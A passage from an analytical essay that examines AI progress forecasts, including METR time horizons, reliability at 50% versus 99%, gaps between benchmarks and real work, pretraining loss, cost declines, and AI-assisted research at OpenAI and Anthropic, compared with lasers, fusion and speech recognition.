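| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |

Someone could expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027 and everyone else in 2040 without contradiction, since the second event includes replacing plumbers and surgeons. Other forecasts differ more than their dates suggest. The expert panel's event should be easier to reach than the one in the 2023 survey, because it leaves out physical work, but the panel's date is three years later. The panel includes economists and policy specialists, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI.

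Recent updates have gone in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* follows named forecasters, who mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. Alexander describes even larger swings on Metaculus, where the crowd's date for a modest form of general AI fell by about 20 years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 for no clear reason, and then fell even further in 2022. So a large update in November 2026 isn't necessarily final.

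### Too slow about everything, or only about tests?

Alexander warned in 2023 against "correcting" AI forecasts for whichever bias one suspects, because optimists and pessimists each notice only the other side's errors. This was a good point when the evidence was mixed. Since then, errors in forecasts about mathematics and language tests have mostly gone in one direction, but other kinds of forecast have not shown this pattern.

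Physical tasks have often taken longer than researchers predicted. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. In November 2026, Erdil was still forecasting that robots would fold it at roughly human speed by the following year. Tasks with a clear score can also take longer than predicted. The same researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it hadn't done so by mid-2023, although it is unclear how hard the leading laboratories tried.

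Driverless taxis made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The expert panel's median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, which would require their share to triple every year. Mayland expected it to double every year, reaching 2.2%. By September 2026, Waymo's rides in California were growing by only about 50% a year. Expansion into new cities could make up some of the difference, but Mayland's forecast currently looks more likely than the panel's.

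People have underestimated more than AI's test scores, and the main evidence is revenue. Even the 421 enthusiasts forecast only about half of what AI companies were earning by the end of 2025, so customers were finding more uses for AI than the enthusiasts expected. High revenue doesn't mean that AI can replace whole employees, though. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people have.

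The record therefore supports adjusting forecasts toward faster progress on tasks that AI can attempt repeatedly and check, and perhaps on revenue, but not on robots or whole jobs. Analysts still disagree about which group AI research belongs in. Patel puts it close to mathematics. Epoch AI notes that the tests of research ability use tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. That supports Patel's view for the parts of research that someone has already turned into well-defined tasks.

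## Which lessons from other technologies carry over to AI?

AI is already useful enough that people pay for it to write software, translate documents and answer questions, so forecasters no longer need to ask whether it works. They still need to ask which tasks it will do next, how reliably, and how soon. The histories of lasers, fusion and speech recognition help most with reliability. They are a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks that are done on a computer and easy to check.

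### How long a task can AI complete?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length reflects how hard the task is for people, and the model may finish it much faster.

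The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and definite criteria for success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the time people take on these tasks to that of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace a day's work by an experienced employee.

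Retrying also fixes only some failures. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could check its answers and retry many times might raise the success rate to about two-thirds, but not to 100%.

### When would AI complete a month of work?

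Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon for some kind of work, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. That 20-fold increase takes about 4.3 doublings. The table also shows the wait if the horizon starts at 27 hours.

| Time per doubling | Wait from 8 hours | Wait from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 16 months | 9 months |
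| 4.3 months | 19 months | 11 months |
| 7 months | 30 months | 18 months |

The 4.3-month figure comes from METR (2026), which in January estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Its estimate for the whole series was 196 days, or about 6.5 months, so seven months is a slightly cautious estimate of the long-run trend.

The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method tried. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would move the forecast date by only about four months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months moves the date by 14 months.

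One new measurement can also be a poor reason to abandon a forecast. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this seemed much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But that model's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original forecast, although the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

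### What a 50% horizon leaves out

A company that let AI pay its bills would want it to succeed far more than half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A rough calculation shows how short a 99% horizon might be. METR's curve is logistic, with success falling as the logarithm of the task's length rises. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The same curve then gives:

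| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 2 minutes |
| 27 hours | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 160 hours | 32 hours | 46 minutes |

The last column is only an illustration, since the curve may not hold that far from the data. But METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace. If they do, going from the first-row model's 50% reliability on eight-hour tasks to 99% would take about 28 months with a doubling every 3.6 months, or four and a half years with a doubling every seven months.

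Whether a user needs 99% reliability depends on how long it takes to find mistakes. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours and AI gets it right half the time. If checking takes one hour, trying AI first takes the person an average of five hours, because they always spend one hour checking and half the time spend another eight doing the job themselves. If checking takes five hours, the average rises to nine hours, and the person would save time by doing the job without AI.

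An AI's rare errors can outweigh its savings. If an AI saves a company $50 on each of 10,000 payments, it saves $500,000 in total. A single mistake that sends $1 million to a thief would lose twice that amount, even though the AI handled 99.99% of the payments correctly.

### Do the tests predict real work?

Laser weapons that passed their tests on US ranges failed on moving vehicles in the Middle East. AI has a milder version of this problem. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed automatic tests.

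OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks from its staff without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two are rough estimates from drawing METR's kind of curve through those two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
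| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Two success rates are very little data, and OpenAI's staff changed which tasks they delegated, so the difference could be partly due to the mix of tasks. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt that reliability is rising as quickly on real work as on tests.

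*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar objection. Naam calculates that at 80% success, benchmarks suggest time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data do for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, though. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would follow METR's trend about 18 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If it keeps widening, forecasters can't use METR's trend to predict when AI will do a month of real research, even if the trend describes the tests accurately.

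AI also does worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings suggest that AI is improving at these tasks too, though they are too coarse to give a doubling time.

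AI's ability can vary widely across the tasks in one job. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. A forecaster who asks when AI will "do AI research" would get a clearer answer by asking about each of these tasks separately.

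### A sudden improvement in prediction

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own computer code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. The new pace is 7.1 times as fast, so loss now falls about as much in six months as it did in three and a half years before.

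The acceleration might not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its newer models may have combined two years of delayed research with a large increase in computing power. In that case, the jump would be a one-time catch-up, and progress would return to a slower trend. This explanation is hard to rule out because the steep part of the data covers less than a year at a single company.

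Forecasters also can't tell from lower loss which jobs AI will be able to do. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

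Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the answers, which may explain why progress has been uneven. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability when developers began relying more on it. The exception was a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that developers had not focused on training for.

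### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every 3.2 months and would fall tenfold in 11 months, whereas the strawberry robot took 22 years to become ten times cheaper.

Some prices have fallen even faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

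Cheaper AI will quickly reach buyers who found it good enough but too expensive. It helps much less when people have to check every answer. If AI does a job for $10 and a person charges $50 to check it, a 13-fold cut in the AI's price only lowers the total from $60 to about $51. The cost of wind power levels off for a similar reason.

### What the mathematical proofs add

About 10,000 AI agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

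The next month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with its size. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic says that its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

These results are much stronger evidence than a high test score, because the answers could not have been in the training data. But they should raise forecasts much less for choosing a company's strategy or treating a patient than for other problems where a computer can check each step.

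AI-generated results can leave even mathematicians with a lot to check. OpenAI released a collection of such results on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument.

### Who uses AI, and what has it changed?

AI companies' revenue in 2025 shows that many customers already found AI worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more work those customers get done.

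The clearest measurements come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. The productivity gain is probably well below eightfold because people write more low-value code when code is easier to produce.

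OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. But the choice was hypothetical, and researchers don't pay for their own use of agents. Some also complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

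This is good evidence of routine use in software and AI research, but weaker evidence about ordinary offices, where staff know less about AI and may have no automatic way to test their work.

### Reasons to expect faster change

Once a company has trained a better AI model, it can offer the model to all its customers on the same day, because copying software is almost instant. By contrast, the US Army will wait five years for 26 laser weapons.

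One model can also do many kinds of work, whereas a better laser doesn't improve both fusion power plants and strawberry robots. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the time horizons differed greatly. If AI's horizon for some kind of office work were 100 times shorter than for software, and both doubled every 3.6 months, the office work would be only about two years behind. This argument is weakest for work that developers can't easily score, because AI may also improve more slowly there.

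AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points the same way. It found that the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully assess the explanation.

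In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and agents were then too weak to have caused this. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. On this account, each company sped up once, and there is no reason to expect another doubling from AI-assisted research.

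In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to METR's work by judging it much more likely that AI will automate AI research soon. Davidson only moderately raised the likelihood that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments even with unlimited AI assistants.

### Reasons to expect slower change

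The supply of chips and electricity limits how many copies of a model can run at once, so the ability to copy software doesn't provide unlimited workers. Falling prices ease this limit, but new uses need the same machines. At OpenAI, agents' running time rose elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

AI can't speed up some kinds of feedback. A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, but a drug trial may need to follow patients for years, and researchers may need months to learn whether a new direction was worth pursuing. AI could propose better drugs or choose better trials without shortening the wait for each result.

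Automating physical work adds the cost of building and maintaining machines, which has already slowed the spread of driverless taxis. Institutions can also change more slowly than the technology. Hospitals, courts and regulators may need evidence about rare failures before they allow AI to act alone, and gathering it requires many real cases.

### Are lasers and fusion the wrong comparison?

Someone might object that laser weapons and fusion plants belong in a different reference class from AI. Both are single-purpose machines that engineers have to build one by one, and a design change may take years to test. AI is general-purpose software that developers can update in weeks.

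The objection is right about speed. A forecaster who applied the average delay from lasers and fusion to AI software would probably predict much slower progress than actually occurs. Speech recognition is a closer comparison because it was also software and depended on neural networks. It reached the error rate of professional transcribers about six years after its breakthrough result, though it still had trouble with noise and unfamiliar accents.

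But hardware can still teach forecasters how to interpret promises and thresholds, which don't depend on what a technology is made of.

| Lesson from earlier technologies | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Tests overstate performance in ordinary use | Yes, especially when users need high reliability |
| An easy success is weak evidence about a harder task | Partly, because one model improves at many tasks, but checkable work is ahead |
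| Wide use comes decades after a demonstration | Often false for software, more plausible for robots |
| Long failure makes success soon unlikely | A weak guide where new methods have removed the old obstacle |
| An official declaration doesn't establish routine use | Yes |

The last lesson applies to a milestone OpenAI announced in September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were finishing only 35% of delegated tasks that took people four to eight hours. Both can be true, because a system that completes some tasks that take days can still fail at most tasks that take several hours.

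OpenAI also said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Without a stated success rate and set of tasks, the company could meet that date while its staff still did most of the difficult work.
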